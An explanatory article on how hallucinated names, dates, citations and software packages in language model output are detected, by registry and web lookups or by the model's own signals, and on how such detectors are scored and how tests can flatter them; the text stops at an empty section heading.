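# Detecting hallucinated entities in language model outputs: external verification and model self-evaluation

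## What is a hallucinated entity, and what can it be checked against?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write a name, date, court case, journal article or software package that does not exist, or one that exists but is wrong in context. Researchers call this hallucination, and the item a hallucinated entity. A detector is any procedure for telling hallucinated entities from correct ones. Some detectors look the entity up in a source outside the model, such as a package registry, a library catalogue or the web. Others use the model itself: the probabilities it assigned to its own words, the numbers inside its network as it wrote, or its answer when asked whether the entity is real.

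### Why fluent text need not refer to anything

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. Software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A year such as "2002" may take two tokens, "20" and "02", so a model can get the century right and the year wrong. Unless developers have connected the model to a search tool, it cannot consult a register of births or a library catalogue and has only its weights, the numbers that training adjusted to fit a huge body of text. The weights encode many facts, but they also encode what thesis titles and case names look like, which is enough for the model to produce a plausible title or name.

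In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

It is tempting to blame the word-by-word procedure. Models do look further ahead than that, though: Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude settling on a rhyme before it begins the line that ends in it. Kalai and colleagues locate the cause elsewhere, in the fitting of any model to a distribution of text. Their argument turns the model into a classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random errors, and call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous statements.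 Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the chance that the model generates an error, |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration that tends to be small after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern separates the right date from the others. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

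The bound would not apply to a model that always replied "I don't know". Later training could make a model admit ignorance more often, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so guessing improves a model's expected score. Hallucinations are likely to appear in names, dates and titles because these are largely arbitrary facts, like birthdays, that nobody can derive from the rest of a biography.

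### Finding the entities in a text

In information extraction, the branch of computing that pulls structured data out of prose, a named entity is something a proper name can refer to, such as a person, city, company or product. In practice, the term also covers dates, sums of money and other quantities. Named entity recognition (NER) software finds where each entity begins and ends in a text, then assigns it a type. From "Jon Fosse won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023" it might extract a person, an award and a date. An entity span is the exact text that an entity occupies.

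Named entity recognition (NER) programs classify words by their form and context, so they tag an invented professor as a person, just as they would a real one. Their output lists the entities to check but doesn't show whether they exist.

Hallucination research uses the word "entity" even more loosely. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) divides biographies into "meaningful units", such as "strategic thinking". *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to pick out people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. The model has some discretion, and a few of the spans it picks are whole clauses in which the things mentioned are real but the relation between them is wrong. The same page therefore contains many more entities under one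 scheme than under the other, so any percentage of "hallucinated entities" depends on the scheme.

### Four kinds of error

The following paragraph is invented, and each of its sentences contains a different kind of problem.

> Jon Fosse, the Norwegian novelist and playwright, won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2021. He was an early influence on Samuel Beckett. Critics often single out his novel *Winter Harbour Psalms*. As a student Fosse read his first poems aloud to a neighbour, Torleif Aasgard.

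| Kind of error | Where it occurs | What a lookup by name finds |
|---|---|---|
| The entity does not exist | *Winter Harbour Psalms* | No such novel in a catalogue, so the lookup catches it |
| A real entity is wrong in its context | "2021" | A real year, a real writer and a real prize, so the error passes |
| A false relation joins real entities | "an early influence on" | Two real writers, so the error passes |
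| No available source confirms or refutes the entity | "Torleif Aasgard" | Nothing, or a namesake, and neither settles the matter |

Catching the wrong year requires a record that pairs laureates with years, which would show that Fosse won in 2023. To catch the false relation, a checker needs a source that describes how the two writers are connected, and a person or program that can interpret it. Beckett won his own Nobel Prize in 1969, when Fosse was ten. A lookup by name reliably exposes only the invented novel, because catalogues of published books are fairly complete. No such catalogue exists for private individuals, so finding no record of the neighbour is little evidence that the neighbour was invented.

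The four kinds correspond to four of the six in an influential taxonomy by Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*. The other two cover opinions and sentences that are false as a whole. In this taxonomy, a sentence has an entity error if changing that one entity would make it true, and a relation error if it needs a different verb, preposition or adjective. The annotation instructions in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) illustrate an entity error with the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, and a relation error with the claim that Barack Obama is Michelle Obama's wife.

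The line between entity errors and relation errors is not always clear. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) classes "Thomas Edison" as an entity error when a model names him as the inventor of the telephone, because the answer should have been Alexander Graham Bell. When a model names him as the inventor of the light bulb, the survey calls it a relation error, because Edison improved existing designs. The two answers have the same form, and the labels differ because the annotator has a different correction in mind for each. The sentence about Beckett could also be corrected by putting in a younger playwright's name.

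The distinction between invented and unverifiable entities has drawn more criticism. Mishra and colleagues call an entity invented if an annotator can establish that it does not exist, and a statement unverifiable if web evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. But a failed search is often the only available evidence that an entity does not exist, and a search can also fail because the truth is obscure. *PFME* (2024), a later system for detecting and editing hallucinations, criticizes these categories as subjective and lacking standard criteria. *HAD* (2025), another taxonomy, classifies fabricated entities as unverifiable information. The difficulty seems to come less from the wording of the categories than from the lack of complete lists to check against. Absence from a complete list is close to proof that an entity does not exist, but without such a list an annotator has to judge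 how surprising it is that a search found nothing.

### Conflict with a document and conflict with the world

So far the standard has been the world at large, but users often supply a narrower source, such as a contract, a news article or a set of search results, and want an answer based on it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, separates source faithfulness (support from the supplied material) from factuality (agreement with the world). Suppose a newspaper misprints the year of Fosse's Nobel Prize as 2021 and a model summarises the article. A summary that repeats 2021 is faithful to the article but factually wrong. If the model writes 2023 instead, the year is correct but the article doesn't support it.

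Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for content that the source does not support, even if true, and it later came to mean factual error in general. They illustrate the resulting confusion with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might well call that reply a hallucination, but a researcher on question answering would not.

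They propose that every evaluation specify the reference that determines what is true, the part of it that the model could see, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. If the official prize records are the reference, "Haruki Murakami" is a false answer to the question of who won the 2023 literature prize, regardless of what the model could see.

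*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data, rather than with the world. Under this definition, a falsehood correctly learned from the training text is a factual error, not a hallucination. The distinction is sensible for someone repairing a model, but it is less helpful to a lawyer, who needs to know whether a case exists and usually cannot inspect the training data. A more suitable definition for detecting hallucinated entities in open-ended text comes from Obeso and colleagues, who instruct their annotating model that an entity must be both real and correct in its sentence.

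Detectors built for supplied documents instead check entities against those documents. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), which covers code and tool output as well as prose, treats the supplied context as the only trusted evidence and defines a "fabricated reference" as an entity or identifier absent from it. A real author whom the context never mentions therefore counts as fabricated. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that models can fabricate an entity even when the retrieved text contains the correct one, and that overlapping keywords can make the wrong entity look supported.

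These definitions classify the claim about the neighbour Aasgard differently. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the claim is unknown and therefore not a hallucination. Obeso and colleagues allow the label "Insufficient Information" but count it as hallucinated. As a result, their detectors flag details more readily, and some true but obscure details enter the data as errors.

### From whole answers to single entities

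Early detectors mostly gave one verdict on a whole response, which works for a trivia answer of a few words but not for a page of biography, because long answers mix true and false items, often in one sentence. Yeh and colleagues give the example "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", where the date is right and the place wrong. Their data set, HalluEntity, holds 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, each with about 120 entities under their broad definition. An editor can do little with a single verdict of "hallucinated" on such a text. Huang and Lane (2026) argue in *SHAM-Bench* for marking spans instead, so that a system can keep the supported content and correct or remove the rest.

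An intermediate approach breaks the response into atomic claims, short sentences that each state one fact, and verifies them one at a time. Claims have the advantage that they can express relations. But Obeso and colleagues object that rewording the text as claims loses the link to the original tokens and has to wait until the sentence is complete. An entity has a definite place in the text, so a detector can score it while the model is still writing. The disadvantage of checking entities is that an error like the one about Beckett has no single hallucinated entity to mark.

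An entity's place in the text is also not always definite. Belikova and Rykov observe that one annotator may mark the smallest wrong phrase while another marks the whole expression around it. Huang and Lane report that ambiguous boundaries remain a problem. In "born in 2002", the error may be the whole phrase, the year, or its last two digits. Still, two people will usually agree more easily on where a name starts and stops than on how many claims a paragraph makes.

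### Evidence outside the model and inside it

Once a detector has an entity to check, it can use evidence from outside the model that generated the entity or from the model itself. An external check compares the entity with a registry, a database, a supplied document or the web. Self-evaluation is any use of the generating model's own signals or answers. A detector may read the probability the model gave to each token of the name, or sample the model several times to see whether the name changes. It may also examine the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce each token, or prompt the model to state its confidence.

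Belikova and Rykov instead sort detectors by whether they need access to the model's internals or only to its text. Text-only detectors can use either external verification or self-evaluation. Searching the web and asking a model about its own answer both need only text, but the model's reply comes from the same weights that produced the doubtful name. Belikova and Rykov also caution that agreement among repeated samples is only an indirect proxy for factual support.

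A model's internal activity may provide useful evidence about whether an entity is hallucinated. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer factual questions by default, and that an internal signal for "known entities" switches off this refusal. The signal is active for the basketball player Michael Jordan. It is inactive for the made-up name Michael Batkin, and the model declines to answer, but when the researchers activated the signal artificially, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. The signal also misfires without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. It therefore tracks familiarity with a name, which does not guarantee that the model has the fact in question.

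Several common designs mix the two sources. One gives the output to another language model that can search the web. To build their training data, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet extract each entity from a response, search for it, and label it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The evidence is external, but a language model chooses the searches and reads the results, and it can hallucinate too. Claude occasionally labeled passages that were not in the response, so the researchers discarded any span that did not match the original text. A second model without search is a weaker check because it also answers from memory and may have learned the same mistakes from much the same text.

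The other mixture is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. In its simplest form the probe of Obeso and colleagues computes, for each token,

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations at that token in one layer of the network, w and b are numbers fitted in training, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The highest p within an entity span becomes the score for the entity. When the probe runs it looks nothing up; all its evidence is inside the model. But the labels used to fit w and b came from the web searches, so the standard of truth came from outside, which matters for the question of whether a model's judgement of its own output is circular. It also means that the probe can learn the annotator's mistakes along with its correct verdicts.

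## How is the accuracy of a detector measured?

A detector that either flags an entity or lets it pass has four possible outcomes. Flagging a hallucinated entity is a true positive (TP), and flagging a correct one is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. Letting a hallucinated entity pass is a false negative (FN), and letting a correct one pass is a true negative (TN). Evaluators count these outcomes against ground-truth labels, the verdicts they treat as right, and compute:

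recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of hallucinated entities that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. The false positive rate is the share of correct entities that it flags. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either is low.

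### Why precision depends on the base rate

Suppose a text contains 100 entities and 15 of them are hallucinated, the same proportion as in HalluEntity, the biography data set of Yeh and colleagues. A detector with 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate, roughly what the best probes of Obeso and colleagues achieve on long texts, catches 10.5 of the 15 on average. It also flags 8.5 of the 85 correct entities, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 55%. If a better model writes the text and gets only 2 entities wrong, the detector catches 1.4 of them and flags 9.8 of the 98 correct ones. Its precision falls to 12.5%, although its recall and false positive rate are unchanged.

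If b is the base rate (the share of all entities that are hallucinated), r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

| Hallucinated entities per 100 | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 5 | 87.5% | 0.78 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 55% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 9.8 | 12.5% | 0.21 |

The top row matters because researchers often build test sets with as many wrong answers as right ones, as Obeso and colleagues do for their trivia questions. Precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision on ordinary text. If 2 in 100 entities were hallucinated, the detector with the same recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.16%, or one false alarm for every 630 correct entities, to reach 90% precision.

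F1 also falls as the base rate falls. When Yeh and colleagues grouped their biographies by the share of entities that were hallucinated, F1 was only about 0.2 in the group with the lowest share, and they concluded that all the methods struggle when errors are sparse. Part of that drop comes from how F1 is calculated, since the F1 of the detector in the table falls from 0.62 to 0.21 even though it is no worse at distinguishing hallucinated entities from the rest.

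### Scores that need no threshold

Many detectors output a risk score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A low threshold catches more hallucinated entities but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a random hallucinated entity gets a higher score than a random correct one, with ties counting half:

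AUROC = Pr(score of hallucinated entity > score of correct entity) + ½ Pr(tie)

Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated entities scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a hallucinated entity with a correct one, and the hallucinated entity has the higher score in five of them, so AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Some researchers score confidence instead of risk and treat correct answers as the positives, as in *ChainUQ* (2026). This does not change AUROC, but it does change precision, recall and F1, which can then mislead. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares a model's score for its own answers with a trained component called a confidence score head. With correct answers as the positives, the self-score has an F1 of 0.90 and the trained component 0.84. But the self-score's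 F1 is high because it accepted nearly every answer, and about four in five answers were correct. Its AUROC is 0.57, barely better than guessing, against 0.88 for the trained component.

AUROC includes thresholds that nobody would use. A detector that flags half of all correct entities is useless to an editor, but AUROC gives that part of the curve as much weight as any other. Obeso and colleagues therefore also report recall at a fixed 10% false positive rate. On competition mathematics problems answered by Llama-3.3-70B, semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies between repeated answers) has a higher AUROC than perplexity (how low a probability the model assigned to its own tokens), 0.793 to 0.780. At a 10% false positive rate, however, perplexity has the higher recall, 43% to 40%.

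The choice of a 10% false positive rate is arbitrary, however. A HalluEntity biography has about 102 correct entities, so this rate means about ten false alarms per biography. Someone who can tolerate only one needs to know the recall at a 1% false positive rate, which can't be calculated from the recall at 10%.

A third option uses the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The area under it, AUPRC, is the average precision over all levels of recall:

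AUPRC = ∫ precision(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1

A random score has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of entities that are hallucinated. An AUPRC of 0.40 is therefore well above chance when 15% of entities are hallucinated, but below chance when half are. Yeh and colleagues favour AUPRC because it ignores true negatives, which in their data are often prepositions and conjunctions. AUPRC can also distinguish between methods that AUROC cannot. Two of their methods, plain token likelihood and a variant that allows for different wordings of the same claim, both have an AUROC of 0.57, but their AUPRCs are 0.17 and 0.25.

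McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, refute the view, held by many researchers, that AUPRC is generally a better measure than AUROC when one class is rare. They show that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. In biographies, that could mean rewarding progress on obscure people, about whom a model makes many errors, over equal progress on famous ones. It seems safest to report AUROC, AUPRC and the base rate, along with precision and recall at the threshold users will face.

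### Measuring the model that writes the text

Precision and recall describe a detector, while a hallucination rate describes the model that produced the text. The two are easy to confuse because the hallucination rate is also the base rate that the detector faces. If the detector does the counting, its mistakes enter the rate as well. The detector in the example flags 19 entities per 100 when 15 are hallucinated, and 11.2 when 2 are. An improvement from 15% to 2% would therefore look like one from 19% to 11%. An evaluator who knows the detector's recall and false positive rate can correct for this:

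b = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Even with perfect labels, there are two ways to average. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked models to recommend software packages and reported both:

pooled rate = all hallucinated packages / all recommended packages

per-prompt average = mean over prompts of (hallucinated packages / recommended packages)

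Suppose a model answers one prompt with ten packages and another with two, and each answer contains one invented package. The pooled rate is 2/12, or 17%. The per-prompt average is the mean of 10% and 50%, or 30%. The pooled rate is the probability that a package picked at random is invented, so answers that list more packages count more, whereas the per-prompt average weights every prompt equally.

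If the model recommends nothing, Djire and colleagues count that prompt as 0 in the per-prompt average. Adding one empty answer to the example lowers the average from 30% to 20%, while the pooled rate stays at 17%. A model could therefore get a perfect per-prompt score by never recommending anything. To counter this, they add a score called Package Utility. For each prompt, they build a reference set of real packages whose descriptions resemble that of the package behind the prompt. The score is the F1 of the recommendations against this set, and an empty answer gets 0. The measure is rough because a useful package with an unusual description earns no credit. Djire and colleagues also correct earlier counts that mistook standard-library modules for invented packages.

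Question answering has the same problem. Obeso and colleagues used a probe to interrupt Llama-3.3-70B and replace risky answers with an admission of ignorance. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. The product of the two, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, fell from about 21% to under 10%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

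Researchers also disagree about how to score refusals when testing detectors. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that judges whole responses, excludes refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) counts them as hallucinations, so a detector earns credit for the easy task of recognising "I don't know".

### Scoring where an error begins and ends

When AUROC is computed over entities, the annotation supplies the entity spans, and the detector only has to score them. Yeh and colleagues average the token scores within a span, while Obeso and colleagues take the highest. When only the last digits of a date are wrong, averaging can dilute a strong signal that the maximum would keep.

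A harder test gives the detector plain text and asks it to mark the errors itself. That was the task in Mu-SHROOM, a competition covering 14 languages at SemEval 2025, a yearly series of contests in language processing. Its main measure is intersection over union (IoU), computed over characters:

IoU = characters marked by both system and annotators / characters marked by either

The sentence "Fosse won the prize in 2021" gives the wrong year. If the annotators mark "2021" and the system marks "in 2021", they share four characters out of seven, for an IoU of 0.57. If the system marks "prize in 2021" instead, the IoU falls to 4/13, or 0.31. An editor would find the wrong year in either case, so a moderate IoU may reflect imprecise boundaries as well as missed errors. When neither the annotators nor the system mark anything, the ratio is 0/0, so test organisers need a rule for scoring text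 without errors.

Mu-SHROOM uses two kinds of label. Hard labels mark the intervals that count as hallucinated, and IoU measures how much the system's intervals overlap with the annotators'. Soft labels give each interval a probability based on how many annotators marked it, and a rank correlation compares the system's probabilities with theirs. *GIL-IIMAS UNAM at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (López-Ponce, Salas-Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked in which film James Bond drives an Aston Martin V12 Vanquish and answered "Skyfall" instead of *Die Another Day*. The paper's system gave the whole word "Skyfall" a hard label and a soft label of 1.0.

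In English, the system by López-Ponce and colleagues reached an IoU of 0.46, compared with 0.65 for the winner and 0.03 for the organisers' neural baseline. The Spanish results show why the competition needs both measures. The winning system had an IoU of 0.53 but a correlation of only 0.01, so its probabilities indicated almost nothing about how much the annotators agreed. López-Ponce and colleagues' system had a lower IoU, 0.28, but a higher correlation, 0.32.

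### When is a score a probability?

If a detector gives an entity a risk of 0.8, a user may reasonably take this as an 80% chance that the entity is hallucinated. The detector is calibrated if such numbers match observed frequencies, so that about 80 of every 100 entities with that score turn out to be hallucinated. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. In the standard version, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sets out, the evaluator sorts predictions into equally wide bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin the evaluator then compares the average score with the share of entities that were in fact hallucinated:

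ECE = Σ (entities in bin / all entities) × |share hallucinated in bin − mean score in bin|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a hallucinated entity and 0 for a correct one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

For both measures, lower is better. Neither can replace AUROC, as illustrated by two hypothetical detectors applied to the text in which 15 of the 100 entities are hallucinated.

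| Detector | Score for hallucinated entities | Score for correct entities | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking, inflated scores | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| One score for everything | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The detector with inflated scores separates correct from hallucinated entities perfectly, but it gives every correct entity an 80% risk. The constant detector has a perfect ECE even though it is useless for finding errors. *CALIBER* (2026) also describes this weakness of ECE. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the Brier score here because only the true probabilities minimise it. That is correct, but a useless detector can still get a better Brier score than another imperfect detector, as the constant detector does in the table.

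*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the first pattern in tests of open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but had a high ECE.

Papers disagree about how much calibration matters. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* calls AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale even when its order is informative. The right choice depends on the use. An editor with time to check twenty entities needs only the ranking, but software that decides by itself whether to print a citation needs a probability to weigh against the harm of a mistake.

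Poor ranking is the harder of the two faults to repair. With some labelled examples, a developer can rescale inflated scores without changing their order, but no rescaling will make a constant score informative. But scores calibrated on text where 15% of the entities are hallucinated will generally be too high on text where only 2% are.

### How a test can flatter a detector

Every measure so far depends on the ground-truth labels being right. For years, researchers testing detectors on question answering often produced labels with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, and computes an F1 score from its length. A common rule labels the answer hallucinated if this score is below 0.3.

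If the reference answer is "1969" and a model writes "Samuel Beckett won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1969", only one of the model's ten words matches, so the score is 0.18 and the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination. If the reference is "9 October 1969" and the model writes "9 October 1968", two of the three words match, so the score is 0.67 and the rule accepts the wrong date.

*The Illusion of Progress* compares ROUGE and an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) with three human annotators on 200 answers. The annotators agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels, against 74% of the judge's. Both methods flagged 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong. The sample was built to include cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample.

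The faulty labels affected some detectors' results much more than others. When the labels came from the judge instead of ROUGE, the AUROC of perplexity on Mistral's answers to one set of questions fell from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a drop of 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure; relative to the original figure, the drop is 31%. Other results barely changed. The average AUROC of semantic entropy on Llama's answers was 0.751 with ROUGE and 0.760 with the judge.

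Length explains much of the distortion. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were correct, so a detector that responded to length appeared to detect errors. Repeating sentences four times raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 without adding any information. Even with the judge's labels, wrong answers tended to be longer. The average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama, not far below the 0.77 of semantic entropy. Any new detector should therefore have to beat length as a baseline.

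Labels from a language model with web search are better but imperfect. Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into reworded Wikipedia passages, and their labelling pipeline caught 80.6% of them while wrongly flagging 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If those rates held on text where 15 of every 100 entities are hallucinated, the pipeline would label about 25 of every 100 as hallucinated, and more than half of those labels would be wrong. The texts in their study probably contain a higher share of errors, because the prompts pushed models for detail. A human checker agreed with 84% of the pipeline's labels, but checked only 50 spans, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. The same pipeline also labels the test set, so a probe can score higher by repeating the pipeline's mistakes.

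Function words can inflate a detector's measured accuracy even when every label is right. HalluEntity counts words such as "he" and "on" as correct entities. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on 15 hallucinated and 85 correct names and dates. If an evaluator adds 100 function words and the detector gives them all very low risk scores, its AUROC rises to 0.86, though it is no better at judging names and dates. Focus, the best method in tests by Yeh and colleagues, assigns zero risk to words outside a set of keywords. It had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.57 for plain token likelihood, and part of that lead may come from recognising which words are names. Yeh and colleagues observe that Focus often flags correct names.

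Choosing the threshold on the test data can also inflate a detector's score. HalluEntity reports each method's F1 at the threshold that gives the best result on the test labels. A user has no such labels and must set the threshold in advance on other data, so these scores are upper limits. Even so, one method's best result was a precision of 0.15, a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.26, the same as flagging every entity.

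The choice of questions also affects measured accuracy. For their trivia test, Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes the questions that the model gets right only some of the time, which may well be the hardest to classify. Some test sets are also too small. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* includes one set with 164 answers and another with 10,541. The margins of error on the smaller set are about eight times as wide, too wide to rank the methods.

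## How well does a registry lookup catch invented software packages?

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people have published, from public registries such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript, RubyGems for Ruby and crates.io for Rust. Language models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. These are probably the easiest hallucinated entities to check. Each registry can supply a list of every name it holds, and installers need the exact name, so a name missing from the list is almost certainly not a public package.

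Checking package names is less straightforward in some languages. Most Go packages are identified by web addresses on sites such as github.com. The site is real even when the package is invented, so a checker has to test the whole path. *Secure or Suspect* (2025), a study of the commands that models write to install Go packages, found that more than half of the github.com addresses were hallucinated.

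### The check, step by step

Asked for monitoring code in JavaScript, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded two packages, "@opentelemetry/auto" and "@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node". npm has the second but not the first, according to Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. A program can find this out in four steps:

1. Extract the package names from the code.
2. Normalise them, so that different spellings of one name match.
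3. Compare them with a dated copy of the registry's list, plus the language's standard library.
4. Flag every name that is absent.

As a formula:

flagged names = extracted names − (registry names ∪ standard-library names)

Package names can be hard to extract from code because an import statement names a module, and the module's name can differ from the package's. For example, "import yaml" in Python loads a module from the package PyYAML. Installation commands such as "pip install" do name packages, but Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found them in only about 7% of model outputs. They therefore also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original task. Churilov instead reads the import statements and matches modules to packages using a table of about 1,157 common module names.

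Package names are simple to normalise. PyPI ignores capitals and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops alike, so "PyYAML" and "pyyaml" are the same package. A lookup also has to allow for standard library modules, such as Python's json and math, which come with the language and aren't listed in any registry.

### How often do models invent packages?

Spracklen and colleagues ran the first large count of invented package names. They gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that another model had written from package descriptions, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million resulting package names, 19.7% were missing from registry lists dated 10 January 2024. The average was at least 5.2% for the commercial models, all versions of GPT, and at least 21.7% for the open ones. The researchers give these averages as minimums because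 attackers might already have registered some invented names, which would then count as valid.

Models often repeated these names. When the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never did. But 81% of the distinct names were each produced by only one model.

These results are out of date because the models are from 2023 and early 2024. In April 2026, Churilov asked five newer models the same questions and collected 199,840 responses.

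| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Responses with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, ranks among the commercial models, so the 2024 gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for leading models. The best commercial rate has hardly changed since the earlier study, in which GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 3.6%. GPT-5.4-mini comes last by one measure and first by the other, largely because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have trained on them. The models also had no search tools, so the figures are weak evidence about coding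 agents that can look up packages.

### False alarms

In studies like these, the registry also supplies the ground-truth labels, so a registry lookup automatically has perfect recall and precision. Its mistakes become visible only when someone audits the packages it flags.

Churilov did such an audit on the paper's earlier versions, which had used package lists from 2025 and treated some module names as package names. The audit confirmed 6,363 of the 7,955 mentions those versions had flagged across the five models, a precision of 80%. Among the mentions it rejected, 906 were correct import statements for real packages, and 299 were packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old lists. Another 305 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, such as ones containing line breaks.

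The stricter replacement check queries each live registry through two separate interfaces, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counts a name as absent only if every query returns "not found". For names that exist, it compares the package's creation date with the time the model wrote the name.

Leaving out the standard library can distort results even more. Djire and colleagues tested eight small open models and found that, in Python, the effect was largest for self-refinement, in which the model reviews its own recommendations and tries again if it finds a fault. Including the standard library in the check lowered the measured hallucination rate for this method from 28.4% to 19.0%, so about a third of the original flags were for modules that every Python user already has. The correction also changed how the methods ranked. Self-refinement had looked worse than greedy decoding, which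 always picks the most probable token, but was now level with it or slightly better. Not every earlier count has this fault, since Churilov looked for standard-library modules among the old candidates and found none.

Extracting package names from code can introduce many errors, as Rust shows. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, report that 22% of the crates (Rust's packages) in code from six models do not exist, with rates from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27% for Claude 4 Opus. Their list of valid crates included the standard library's five crates, the compiler's own crates and alternative names from project files, yet 45% of the flagged names were modules inside the standard library, such as "thread". Zheng and colleagues attribute this to models confusing modules with crates.

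The Rust rates are probably much too high, and the extraction rule may be part of the reason. It treats whatever comes before a double colon as a crate, but in Rust a type can also appear there. The flagged names include "myenum" and "servicebuilder", which look like ordinary types. Five of the ten most frequent flagged names look like standard types with a stray "t" in front, such as "tu32" and "thashset", perhaps because the program misread tab characters.

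### Do models recognise the packages they invented?

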